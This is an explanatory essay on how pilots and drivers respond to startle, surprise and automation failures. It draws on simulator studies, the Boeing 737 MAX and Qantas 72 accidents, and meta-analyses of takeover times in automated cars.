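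Many pilots missed steps even when they knew the stall was coming. Landman and colleagues lacked the means to train them to full proficiency, so the experiment can't show whether more thorough drilling would have protected them. Bainbridge advised relying on overlearned responses when time is short, which works only if people can still carry out those responses when surprised.

### Startle, surprise and the work of flying

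An unexpected stall is both surprising and somewhat startling. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the two effects. Twenty-six professional pilots, with between 280 and 25,500 flying hours, each made eight short flights alone in a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft.

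During each flight, the pilots heard a series of numbers over their headsets. They had to click a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one, but were told to put flying first. Their reaction time was therefore a rough measure of how much attention they had left. The researchers averaged each pilot's reaction time over the ten numbers after the event, which took 28 seconds, and subtracted that pilot's reaction time on the runway. After each flight, the pilots filled in questionnaires that gave startle and surprise scores from 1 to 5.

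| Flight | Did the event need correcting by hand? | Startle | Surprise | Average slowing of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure after take-off | Yes | 2.8 | 4.0 | 460 ms |
| One wing flap fails to extend | Yes | 2.6 | 4.2 | 330 ms |
| Cargo slides towards the tail | Yes | 2.6 | 4.1 | 330 ms |
| Bird strike sets off a false stall alarm | No | 2.9 | 4.3 | 290 ms |
| Main flight display goes black | No | 2.1 | 3.9 | 170 ms |
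| Normal take-off | No | 1.2 | 1.9 | 130 ms |
| Lightning strike at night | No | 3.3 | 3.4 | 120 ms |
| Normal landing | No | 1.3 | 1.8 | 90 ms |

The main analysis adjusted for differences between the flights and for how much each pilot tended to slow down in general. With those adjustments, each extra point on the startle rating went with a response 49 milliseconds slower (standard error 17). The separate estimate for surprise was 2 milliseconds per point, indistinguishable from zero. Neither rating predicted how many numbers the pilots got right.

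What happened to the aircraft mattered more than how startled the pilots were. With startle and surprise held equal, clicks were 257 milliseconds slower during the engine failure than during a normal take-off, 137 milliseconds slower with the sliding cargo, and 131 milliseconds slower with the faulty flap. Moving from the bottom of the startle scale to the top would add only 196 milliseconds. The engine failure was also the only event in which accuracy was clearly lower than during a normal take-off, by about 25 percentage points.

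The lightning strike startled the pilots most on average, but over the whole 28 seconds they clicked about as fast as during a normal take-off. Their reactions slowed sharply at first and then recovered. In the three flights that the pilots had to correct by hand, their reactions stayed slow throughout the measurement. They also stayed slow during the false stall alarm, perhaps because the alarm never stopped.

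Every pilot who had an engine failure also had to correct for it by hand, so these figures don't separate the effect of the failure from that of the physical work of flying. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest varying the amount of manual control independently of the event.

The lack of an effect of surprise should also be interpreted cautiously. Clicks were slower on the more surprising of the eight flights, but eight is very few for a correlation, and the surprising events were often those that needed the most work. The events may also have been too simple to require much reframing, since a pilot who doesn't expect an engine failure still knows what one is. The questionnaire may be at fault too. Chen (2025), in *Quantifying Startle and Surprise*, describes how the startle and surprise scales were developed and concludes that researchers still have to establish whether the surprise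 scale predicts performance.

The 49-millisecond delay is small compared with a time budget of several seconds, and it affected a side task rather than the handling of the failure. Some of the slowing may have been correct behaviour, because the pilots had instructions to prioritise flying over clicking. Still, the result suggests that a startled pilot has slightly less attention to spare for other demands.

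Pilots with more flying hours slowed down less on the side task, but they didn't necessarily feel calmer. When Chen combined data on 89 airline pilots from four earlier studies, flying hours had no significant relation to reported startle, surprise or stress. Pilots who were more anxious by temperament did report more stress.

Two other recent studies disagree about whether startle does any harm. Duchevet and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Independent and Combined Effects of Startle and Surprise*, found much as Chen and colleagues did that startle caused a temporary disruption and surprise had no separate effect. Schwartz, Deniel and Causse (2025) found no such impairment in *Effects of Startle on Cognitive Performance and Physiological Activity*. Their participants did slightly better after a startle when the task was mentally demanding.

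Schwartz and colleagues gave people a single task in a laboratory, and Chen and colleagues suggest that participants who felt no threat could quickly make up for the startle. This explanation is only partly convincing, because pilots in a simulator also know that they are safe. The number of tasks may matter more. Someone with one task can direct the extra arousal towards it, while someone already flying an aircraft has to neglect something. Startle's effect on performance therefore probably depends on what else the person is doing, although no experiment has yet compared the two situations directly.

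### Practising with less warning

If pilots struggle because an emergency doesn't look like the one they practised, a natural remedy is to make practice less predictable. Landman tested this on 20 airline pilots in a simulated light twin-engined aircraft. When one engine produces more thrust than the other, the aircraft turns and rolls towards the weaker side. The pilot can hold it straight with the controls, but these become less effective as the aircraft slows. Below about 80 knots, they can't overcome the thrust of one engine at high power.

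All the pilots flew 14 short exercises with engine or rudder failures, about half an hour of flying in total. Ten flew them in a mixed order, and the timing and side of the failure varied. Before each new pair of exercises, they knew only that something would go wrong. The other ten repeated near-identical exercises in blocks, and the instructor told them beforehand what would fail and how to respond.

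Both groups then flew a circuit that combined the problems. The right engine lost 60% of its thrust during take-off, and later the rudder lost 80% of its effectiveness. To land, the pilots had to keep their speed up or use little power. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, but only two of the ten with predictable practice did. Four of the other eight came down off the runway, and four lost control in the air.

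Three pilots in the predictable group opened the throttle when they lost control of the roll. Adding power is a natural response to low speed, but here most of the power came from one side, so it made the problem worse. When the aircraft slowed to 80 knots near the end of the circuit, the pilots with varied practice had the throttle of the good engine at 19% on average, compared with 56% in the predictable group. The pilots with varied practice had not named the engine failure any sooner, so their advantage was that they understood what it meant for the landing.

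The benefit did not carry over to an unrelated problem, in which the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low. The groups took 118 and 136 seconds on average to identify the fault, not a significant difference. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots a principle they could apply in a new situation, but there was no sign that it made them better at handling surprise in general.

The test also came shortly after the practice, so the effect may not last. Three pilots in the varied group had already lost control of the roll during practice and may have learned from it, though the difference between the groups was still significant without them.

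Unpredictable practice doesn't need more training hours, but it makes pilots' scores harder to compare. Landman recommends keeping some predictable repetition, especially while pilots are still learning a procedure. This seems sensible because a pilot who doesn't know the recovery gains little from having to guess when to use it.

### Routines for calming down and looking around

Airlines have also adopted short routines that pilots can use in any emergency, including one that nobody has practised. Two examples are "Reset, Observe, Confirm" and "Breathe, Analyse, Decide". *Startle Effect Management* (Field and colleagues, 2018), a study for Europe's aviation safety agency, tested a similar routine. The pilots rated it 8.3 out of 10 on average and gathered more information after learning it, but the study did not establish whether they made better decisions.

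Landman tested decisions directly with a routine called COOL:

- Calm down: take a deep breath, sit upright, and relax the shoulders and hands.
- Observe: call out the basic instrument readings and what the aircraft is doing.
- Outline: say what the problem seems to be.
- Lead: make a plan and follow it.

Twelve airline pilots learned the COOL routine, and twelve others had comparable training without it. All 24 then flew four emergencies alone in the simulator. The pilots who had learned COOL completed the full routine in about 90% of their flights. The researchers scored each pilot on a list of desirable actions.

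| What the researchers scored | Typical score with COOL | Typical score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 60% | 80% |
| Identifying the problem | 60% | 60% |
| Later decisions | 50% | 40% |

The scores are medians, and the differences in immediate control and later decisions were statistically significant. The gain came from the precautions the COOL pilots took. After one flap failed to extend, eight of the twelve COOL pilots avoided lowering the flaps further, which would have made the aircraft harder to control, compared with five of the others. After the cargo slid back, five of eleven COOL pilots flew higher to gain a margin, compared with one of eleven in the other group. The COOL pilots understood this fault no better than the others, since nobody in either group worked out that the cargo had moved.

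The pilots with the COOL routine did worse in the first seconds. When the flap failed, all twelve pilots without the routine kept the aircraft from banking beyond 40 degrees, but only eight of the COOL pilots did. When the cargo slid back and the nose pitched up, ten COOL pilots let it rise beyond 20 degrees. Recordings survived for eight of them, and five of those eight had begun calling out readings before they regained control. One took a breath and noted that the nose was more than 30 degrees up, the bank was zero and a stall warning was sounding. The instructor had told all of them that flying the aircraft came first, and they had understood.

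A routine like this delays the person's response. The delay is worthwhile when the aircraft is stable and the next decision is minutes away, but dangerous when the nose is rising. The routine didn't measurably calm the pilots. COOL pilots rated their anxiety at 5.0 out of 10 on average and the others at 3.9, which was not a significant difference. If the routine helped, it was probably by making pilots look at the whole situation.

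Landman suggested a shorter version in which pilots first stabilise the flight path, then take a breath and check the instruments. It addresses the error pilots made in the experiment, but the study did not test it.

Getting pilots to use a routine at all can be difficult. The Luxembourg airline Luxair asked its pilots to respond to startle by slowly turning their heads from the side window across the instruments to their colleague. They learned the method from an eight-minute video during regular simulator training. Only nine of 38 Boeing 737 pilots used it after a simulated bomb explosion, and only four of 18 pilots on a smaller aircraft did so during a double engine malfunction.

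Many pilots forgot the method or thought it didn't fit the situation, and some saw no point in looking out of the side window. So few used it that Landman could not measure its effect on performance. The COOL pilots received more explanation and practice, and knew the experiment was about their routine, which probably explains much of the difference in use.

Most evidence from real flights comes from interviews. For *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues interviewed ten pilots at a European airline that had taught a "reset" routine since 2017. Its steps are to announce the reset, press back into the seat, breathe, tense and relax the muscles, and check on the other pilot.

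All ten pilots approved of the routine, and some said it had calmed them or helped them notice a warning light they had missed. They valued the check on their colleague most, because it could show that the other pilot was still absorbed in what had gone wrong. They rarely used every step, and hardly anyone did the muscle exercise. Seven of the ten were instructors, so they may have liked the routine more than most pilots would.

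From the interviews, Vlaskamp and colleagues also identified what they call the startle paradox: the more stressed a pilot is, the more useful the routine would be, and the stronger the urge to skip it and act. But acting immediately is sometimes right, as when the cabin loses pressure at high altitude and the crew must put on oxygen masks and descend quickly. The interviewed pilots saw little room for a reset in that situation. The researchers suggest doing it after the urgent manoeuvre, when it might help the crew with whatever comes next. This is consistent with the COOL results, though nobody has tested whether a delayed reset improves the rest of a flight.

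### Startle as an explanation for accidents

Simulator experiments probably understate how strongly pilots react to real danger, because nobody in a simulator expects to die and people who arrive for training expect something to fail. At Luxair, 17 of the 38 Boeing 737 pilots already knew about the bomb. Chen and colleagues accept that their pilots were probably less startled than pilots in a real emergency. Intense fear might also affect people in other ways, so real startle may not simply produce larger versions of the effects seen in a simulator.

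The samples are small, with only 10 or 12 pilots per group in the training experiments. Studies of this size can detect large effects but easily miss moderate ones, so the lack of a significant difference in anxiety, for example, is weak evidence that the routine did not affect it. Many of the pilots also flew alone, whereas airline pilots work in pairs and can correct each other. Much of the evidence for the model comes from studies Landman co-authored, so the model would benefit from tests by independent groups.

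Unlike experimenters, accident investigators usually can't measure startle. They may infer it from an abrupt movement of the controls, as Landman does in suggesting that the pilot flying Air France 447 was perhaps startled. But it is circular to then use startle to explain that same movement. An abrupt movement can have other causes, such as a false instrument reading or a mistaken belief about what the aircraft is doing.

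Interviewing survivors is of limited help. Some of the pilots Vlaskamp and colleagues interviewed described how surprise had impaired them, but then said they hadn't used the reset because they weren't really surprised. The researchers attributed this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once its outcome is known.

Surprise is also too common to explain an accident by itself. Chen cites a survey in which 200 airline pilots reported being surprised by automation an average of three times a year. Of the 180 cases recorded, 90% did not put the aircraft into an undesired state and only 1% led to damage. An investigator who finds that a crew was surprised before a crash therefore still has to explain why that crew did not cope when most do.

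Landman criticises the popular account in which emotion "hijacks" the rational brain. In many accidents, the crew first underestimates the problem, and stress builds after they fail to understand it. On West Caribbean Airways flight 708 in 2005, the captain apparently mistook a stall for an engine failure and disregarded two warnings from the first officer that the aircraft was stalling. A breathing exercise would not have corrected his diagnosis. The crew had earlier asked air traffic control for a lower altitude without declaring an emergency, which suggests that they were not alarmed enough.

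Frames can become as empty an explanation as startle, since one can always say that someone who did the wrong thing had the wrong frame. Landman concedes that frames have no clear boundaries and that the model does not separate a pilot's picture of the present situation from their general knowledge. But researchers have also used frames to predict errors, which is an advantage over startle as an after-the-fact explanation. When they gave people a false expectation about the bank angle or the next event, performance deteriorated as predicted.

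An explanation based on startle or a mistaken frame is stronger when there is evidence for it besides the error itself. For example, before Flash Airlines flight 604 crashed in 2004, the aircraft slowly rolled from a left turn into a right one, and the first officer told the captain that it was turning right. The captain asked, "How turning right?" and then rolled it further to the right. Investigators disagreed about the cause of the crash, but the captain's question is direct evidence of surprise that does not depend on how he moved the controls.

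## Automation acting on false data: the Boeing 737 MAX and Qantas 72

Two Boeing 737 MAX crews had to keep countering the automation after they corrected a problem, which pilots in most of the simulator experiments did not have to do. In October 2018 and March 2019, software on their aircraft responded to false data from one sensor by pushing the nose down, and did so again five seconds after each correction. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In 2008, flight computers on an Airbus A330, Qantas flight 72, had also pitched the aircraft down because of false data, but the crew landed it.

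### How one sensor moved the tail

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found during development that the engines and their housings tended to raise the nose further when the angle of attack was already steep. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally raise and lower the nose with the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the stabiliser. The stabiliser's position sets the trim, the attitude the aircraft holds when nobody pushes or pulls on the control column. If the stabiliser moves far towards nose-down, the pilots have to pull hard to stay level.

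The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the original MCAS logic in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS moved the stabiliser when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the angle-of-attack reading from a single sensor exceeded a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

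This makes sense when the sensor works, because the angle of attack falls as the nose comes down, and MCAS then returns the stabiliser to where it started. On the accident flights, the false reading stayed high whatever the aircraft did, so the cycle would not end on its own.

The same reading also set off the stick shaker, a stall warning that rattles the captain's control column. It corrupted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings, which triggered alerts that they disagreed with the first officer's. None of these alerts was about the stabiliser. On the Ethiopian flight, a ground-proximity voice warned the crew not to sink, and later an overspeed alarm sounded while the stick shaker was still running, so the crew were being warned that they were flying both too fast and too slowly. So many alarms at once make it harder for a crew to reframe the situation.

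### Three crews, one fault

Lion Air flight 43 was the last flight its aircraft completed before the first crash. A different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610 on 29 October 2018. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019.

| | Lion Air 43 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor's error | About 20° | About 20° | Up to 59° |
| MCAS commands | Several before the crew cut the power | More than 20 | Four, one of them after the crew had cut the power |
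| Electric trim power | Cut, restored, cut again | Left on | Cut, then restored |
| Trim wheel turned by hand | Used until landing | Not used | First officer could not move it |
| Outcome | Landed | 189 people killed | 157 people killed |

The written fallback was the runaway stabiliser procedure. In the NTSB's summary, the pilots hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, move two switches to "cutout", and trim the aircraft by hand. The cutout switches disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, which stops MCAS but also disables the pilots' own electric trim.

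The crew of flight 43 countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then cut the power to the electric trim, restored it, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut it again. Restoring the power confirmed where the fault was, and the aircraft still had enough margin to survive the test. Because the crew had been correcting each movement, the stabiliser was probably not far out of position when they switched to the hand wheel. They also worked through the checklists for unreliable airspeed and disagreeing altitudes. After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a pressure warning light to an engineer, but the NTSB's list of what he reported does not include the trim problem.

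On flight 610 the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed, so the crew evidently distrusted their instruments. After the first two MCAS movements, they extended the flaps for almost two minutes. The movements stopped because MCAS can't operate with the flaps out, but nothing in the cockpit indicated this. The movements resumed when the crew retracted the flaps. Over the next six minutes the crew reversed more than 20 of them with the electric switches, but did not fully reverse the last few.

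### Why flight 302's crew could not use the wheel

A few days after the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading to the runaway stabiliser procedure. It also instructed pilots to leave the stabiliser trim switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines revised its manual accordingly, so the crew of flight 302 had a written procedure for this failure.

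Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB) reconstructed the flight in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total. Just after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees. The crew tried three times to engage the autopilot, and the third time it stayed on for about half a minute. It was using the same false data, so it lowered the nose to gain speed the aircraft did not need, and then disconnected.

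Four seconds later, at 05:40:00, MCAS began to move the stabiliser. In nine seconds it went from 4.6 units to 2.1, on a scale where 4 is neutral and lower numbers are nose-down. The captain was now pulling with about 90 pounds (41 kilograms) of force. He trimmed nose-up for two seconds, which brought the stabiliser only to 2.3 units. Five seconds later, MCAS moved it nose-down again. He then trimmed nose-up for nine seconds and got it back to 2.3, less than halfway from its lowest point to its position when the autopilot disconnected.

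The first officer then suggested the cutout switches, twice. The captain agreed, and they cut power to the stabiliser motor 38 seconds after the first MCAS movement had begun. The first officer had very little experience but had diagnosed the fault correctly, and the stabiliser did not move when MCAS issued its next command. However, it remained at 2.3 units, and without power the crew could not use the motor to bring it back.

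The aircraft was also accelerating. Because the speed readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed, the flight management computer had stopped sending valid commands to the automatic throttle. The crew received no explicit alert about this, and the engines stayed near take-off power. The aircraft was flying at 332 knots when the crew cut the trim power, and it passed its 340-knot limit about 40 seconds later.

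The hand wheel moves the stabiliser mechanically, so the pilot has to turn it against the air loads on the stabiliser. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* explains why these loads can make the wheel almost impossible to turn. When a pilot pulls back to hold the nose up, the force on the elevators makes the stabiliser harder to move, and higher speed adds to the load. The crew could not stop pulling, because the aircraft would then dive.

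When the captain asked whether the trim was working, the first officer said it was not and offered to try it manually. The cockpit recorder recorded a click that sounded like the trim wheel's handle folding out. Five seconds later, the first officer said the manual trim was not working.

A technique for this situation did exist. *From Aviation Week*, a forum copy of one of the magazine's articles, describes a "roller coaster" in three steps:

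1. Let the nose drop, which takes the load off the elevators.
2. Turn the wheel while the aircraft descends.
3. Pull the nose up again, and repeat until the aircraft is in trim.

The procedure, which the article calls little known, also uses a lot of height. *Ethiopian MAX Crash Simulator Scenario Stuns Pilots* (2019), a forum summary of the same simulator session, gives the starting conditions as 10,000 feet and 250 knots, with the stabiliser set at about 2 units. The pilots could not turn the wheel until they used the roller coaster procedure, and they then lost 8,000 feet during the recovery. Flight 302 was only about 3,000 feet above the airport when the first officer tried the wheel, and it was flying about 90 knots faster than the simulator's starting speed. The forum summary is a second-hand account of one session, but it agrees with FlightGlobal's *Simulator tests demonstrate 737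 Max manual trim difficulties*, which reports tests in conditions that could leave pilots struggling or unable to trim by hand.

For two and a half minutes after the cutout, the crew held the column back with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kilograms). The nose rose only when both pilots pulled, so it fell whenever the first officer let go to use the radio or the trim wheel. They had read out "left alpha vane", the faulty sensor, from the caution lights, but knowing which sensor had failed gave them no new way to move the stabiliser.

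At 05:43:04 the captain said that the pitch was "not enough". A few seconds later he said "Put them up", and the recorder picked up a click like the cutout switches moving back. The crew tried the autopilot again, and someone made two very short nose-up inputs with the electric trim, confirming that the power was back on. The recordings don't show why they restored it. Most likely, the pilots were exhausted and wanted to use the motor because they couldn't move the trim with the wheel. They may also have hoped that the autopilot would take over.

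The two short inputs left the stabiliser at 2.3 units. Five seconds after the second input, MCAS ran it down to 1 unit. The nose dropped by more than 8 degrees in 3.5 seconds, and pulling with up to 180 pounds (82 kilograms) of force did not bring it back up. The recordings end 23 seconds after this last activation began.

Restoring the power went against the FAA's directive, but if the crew had obeyed it, they would have had to keep pulling back on the control column until the aircraft slowed enough for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. The wheel was most likely to work if a crew reduced thrust early and used the electric trim to bring the stabiliser most of the way back before cutting its power. The fallback therefore worked best before the failure had fully developed, and the time to use it shrank as the speed rose. This crew noticed, understood, chose and acted, but the last term of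 the timing condition, machine response, failed.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Aircraft makers rate each possible failure by how much harm it could do, and the rating determines how rigorously they have to analyse it. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". That rating depended on what pilots would do. According to the NTSB, Boeing used four assumptions that were consistent with FAA rules and guidance:

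- Pilots readily recognise an unwanted control movement and can counteract it with the normal controls, without a specific procedure.
- Doing so takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by re-trimming.
- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised.

The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports the Indonesian investigation's finding that Boeing assumed crews would deal with the malfunction correctly within three seconds. The Ethiopian crew needed 38 seconds to reach the cutout switches. The FAA's flight test guide also treated the heavy forces after a failure as brief, because the pilot was expected to trim them away quickly. Flight 302's pilots held against such forces for two and a half minutes because they had no working means of trimming.

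Boeing tested the failure with pilots in a simulator, but reproduced only the stabiliser movement, without the false sensor reading that would cause it in service. The pilots therefore saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop, with no stick shaker or disagreement alerts. Like predictable simulator practice, the test measured whether pilots could respond to an obvious runaway stabiliser, but not whether they could recognise one among other alarms.

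The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of multiple alerts. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that neither crew had responded as the manufacturer and the regulator expected, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). In seven recommendations, the board asked the FAA to have manufacturers reassess the MAX and every other US-certified airliner with all the accompanying alerts included, and to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. It also called for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

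Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. The FAA's return-to-service order of November 2020 required MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high angle of attack, with a movement small enough for pilots to counter with the column alone. These changes reduce the need for pilots to respond quickly and correctly, which is more dependable than asking them to do so. A month later the US Congress barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after 2022 unless their alerting systems help crews prioritise corrective actions. In late 2022 Congress lifted that deadline for two further MAX models, on condition that Boeing add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. In 2024 the FAA revised its general rule on how manufacturers assess the safety of aircraft systems.

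### Pilot skill or design

The case against the pilots starts with flight 43. Soon after the Lion Air crash, Fortune (2018) quoted Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator, who asked "why one crew was able to cope" and the next was not. Flight 610's pilots had kept their aircraft under control for about ten minutes, so they had time to try the cutout switches. Flight 302's pilots had the revised manual, but they left the engines near take-off power, trimmed too little before cutting power to the electric trim, and then restored it.

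Official investigators also disagreed about flight 302. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, investigators had long accepted that mistakes in design and certification created the conditions for the crash, but some people involved in the inquiry thought pilot performance played an even greater role. The BEA and the NTSB said the final report had ignored or suppressed information from the flight recorders. Both published separate comments, a step that Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments* calls highly unusual.

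The Indonesian investigators divided responsibility more widely. Their report listed nine contributing factors and treated Boeing as the catalyst (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). According to findings reproduced by AirInsight, MCAS was vulnerable because it relied on one sensor, and it was inappropriate to count on crews to carry out memorised procedures.

Together, the three flights support the design argument more strongly. No crew responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew who survived let several activations pass before they recognised the problem. The A330 crews who lost their speed readings before Air France 447 did not carry out the written procedure either. When every crew in the record departs from an assumption, the assumption is wrong, even if a better crew might have saved the aircraft. The NTSB similarly says that designers should limit the consequences of human error.

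Still, the critics are right that the investigation should have examined the crew's actions closely. The high thrust setting helped make the manual trim wheel unusable, and training can teach pilots to reduce thrust and trim before they cut electricity to the trim motor. Treating design as the whole explanation would keep other crews from learning that lesson. But Flight 302's captain had reasons for leaving the thrust high. His stick shaker was warning of a stall, and false data had covered his entire speed scale with the red and black stripes that mark unsafe speeds.

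### Qantas 72

If MCAS had used data from a second angle-of-attack sensor, it could have detected that the two disagreed. The A330 has three of these sensors, but on Qantas flight 72 the flight control computers still acted on bad data from one source.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. Three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs) each supplied the flight computers with airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and other data. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the accident to the first unit. Its report *In-flight upset* (2011) found that the unit had probably begun attaching the label for one quantity to the value of another, so that other systems received brief, wildly wrong values marked as valid.

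The flight computers normally averaged the angle of attack from the first two of three units. If either differed sharply from the other two readings, the computers used a stored value instead for 1.2 seconds. This dealt with almost every spike. But after the 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted the next values without checking them, so a second spike at exactly that moment got through. One such spike, of 50.6 degrees, produced an average of 26 degrees. The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall and moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down.

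The first officer had left for a rest break about a minute before the autopilot disconnected, and a second officer had taken the seat. Stall and overspeed warnings began to sound. The captain's speed and altitude readings were fluctuating, so he flew by the standby instruments and the other pilot's display. He briefly engaged the second autopilot, disconnected it, and asked the second officer to call the first officer back.

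Two minutes after the bad data began, the nose dropped abruptly to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. When it did, he recovered without pulling too hard, having lost 690 feet. More than 60 passengers were sitting with their belts undone, and the drop threw almost everyone without a fastened seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members were hurt, 12 people seriously.

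The crew followed the instructions on the warning screen, which included restarting one of the flight computers. Less than three minutes after the first drop, while they were still reading messages, the nose went down again. This time it reached about 3.5 degrees and the aircraft lost 400 feet. Again, the captain's control stick had no effect at first.

From then on, the crew didn't know what the computers would do next. Messages kept replacing each other on the screen too quickly to deal with, and the pilots couldn't silence the alarms. The automatic trim had stopped working, so they believed the aircraft was in direct law, the simplest control mode. In fact it was in alternate law, so the stall protection that had contributed to the first drop was off. The ATSB thought there was little chance of further drops as large as the first, but the crew couldn't have learned that from anything in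 the cockpit.

The Qantas 72 pilots allowed for another drop in their decisions. The captain disconnected the automatic thrust and flew by hand for the rest of the flight. The second autopilot would probably have worked and reduced his workload, but it would not have prevented another drop, and he could react sooner with his hand on the stick. The pilots diverted to Learmonth, about 150 kilometres away, and declared an emergency after hearing how serious the injuries were. They kept the cabin crew strapped in, even though injured passengers needed help, because another drop could have hurt more people.

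The pilots reached the airline's maintenance staff by satellite phone. The staff noticed that the messages all involved the first ADIRU, but they had no remedy. They later suggested switching off one flight computer, but doing so changed nothing. The pilots stopped relying on a diagnosis and concentrated on landing. They descended in wide, cautious turns, tested the controls above 10,000 feet, and lined up with the runway about 28 kilometres out. They landed 50 minutes after the first drop.

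Height and time helped the Qantas crew a great deal. Each false command lasted about two seconds and ended by itself, miles above the ground, whereas MCAS kept activating close to the ground. The Qantas crew also had three pilots to share the work. The ATSB considered it very unlikely that this fault could have destroyed the aircraft, and found no other case in 28 million flight hours on A330s and the related A340s. Airbus later rewrote the software.

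Switching off the air-data part of the faulty unit in the first two minutes would have prevented both drops. The ATSB did not think a crew could reasonably have worked this out, because no message or procedure pointed to it. On a 2006 flight with the same unit, the pilots took 30 minutes to switch it off, and did so only after noticing an intermittent fault light. In December 2008, after Airbus issued a procedure, the crew of another Qantas A330 with the same kind of failure did it in 28 seconds. The switch takes no strength and works at any speed, unlike the 737's trim wheel.

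## Driving experiments on taking back control

Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on how quickly and how well drivers take back control from an automated car. A company that sells these cars has to make an assumption about how quickly ordinary drivers will respond, even though they may be watching a film when they have to take over. Boeing made a similar assumption about trained crews, expecting them to deal with an unwanted nose-down movement within three seconds.

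The experiments cover two of the industry's standard levels of driving automation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in when needed, even without an alert. At Level 3, the driver may do something else but must take over when the car signals.

### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, a participant sits in a simulator and reads, watches a video or uses a phone while the car drives itself along a motorway. An alarm then signals that they must take over, often just as an obstacle appears in the lane ahead, and they have to brake or steer around it. In *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) trace this design to a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, which gave distracted drivers 5 or 7 seconds to take over.

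Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Many also record when the driver looks up and when their hands reach the wheel. To judge the quality of the takeover, they measure how hard the car brakes and swerves, how close it comes to the obstacle and whether it crashes.

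In these experiments, the time budget runs from the request until the car would hit the obstacle. The time budget in the timing condition is shorter because it ends when braking must begin. At 120 km/h, a car covers 233 metres in 7 seconds. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it needs the last 69 metres to stop, so the driver must start braking within 4.9 seconds.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest pooled analysis, covering 129 experiments and 4,556 participants. It includes 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and the individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

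Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing one experiment with another.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
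| Visual task with hands free instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of by a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

\* Five or fewer experiments.

What drivers hold therefore seems to matter more than whether they look at a screen. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover might be urgent, and suggest a mounted display could be safer. They found no consistent effect of age.

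Practice makes many published takeover times misleadingly short. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people took part in more than one condition, so they often knew what was coming. A driver on the road might get a first urgent request after months of uneventful trips, so the first response in an experiment is a better guide to that situation than the average of several.

Researchers disagree about whether heavier traffic lengthens or shortens takeover times. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates heavier traffic with shorter times and suggests that it makes drivers more attentive. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, and they explain that drivers need time to look around before they act. Körber and colleagues varied the traffic directly in an experiment, and their results support Zhang's finding. Young drivers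 with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. The 51-study result may partly reflect other differences between the studies.

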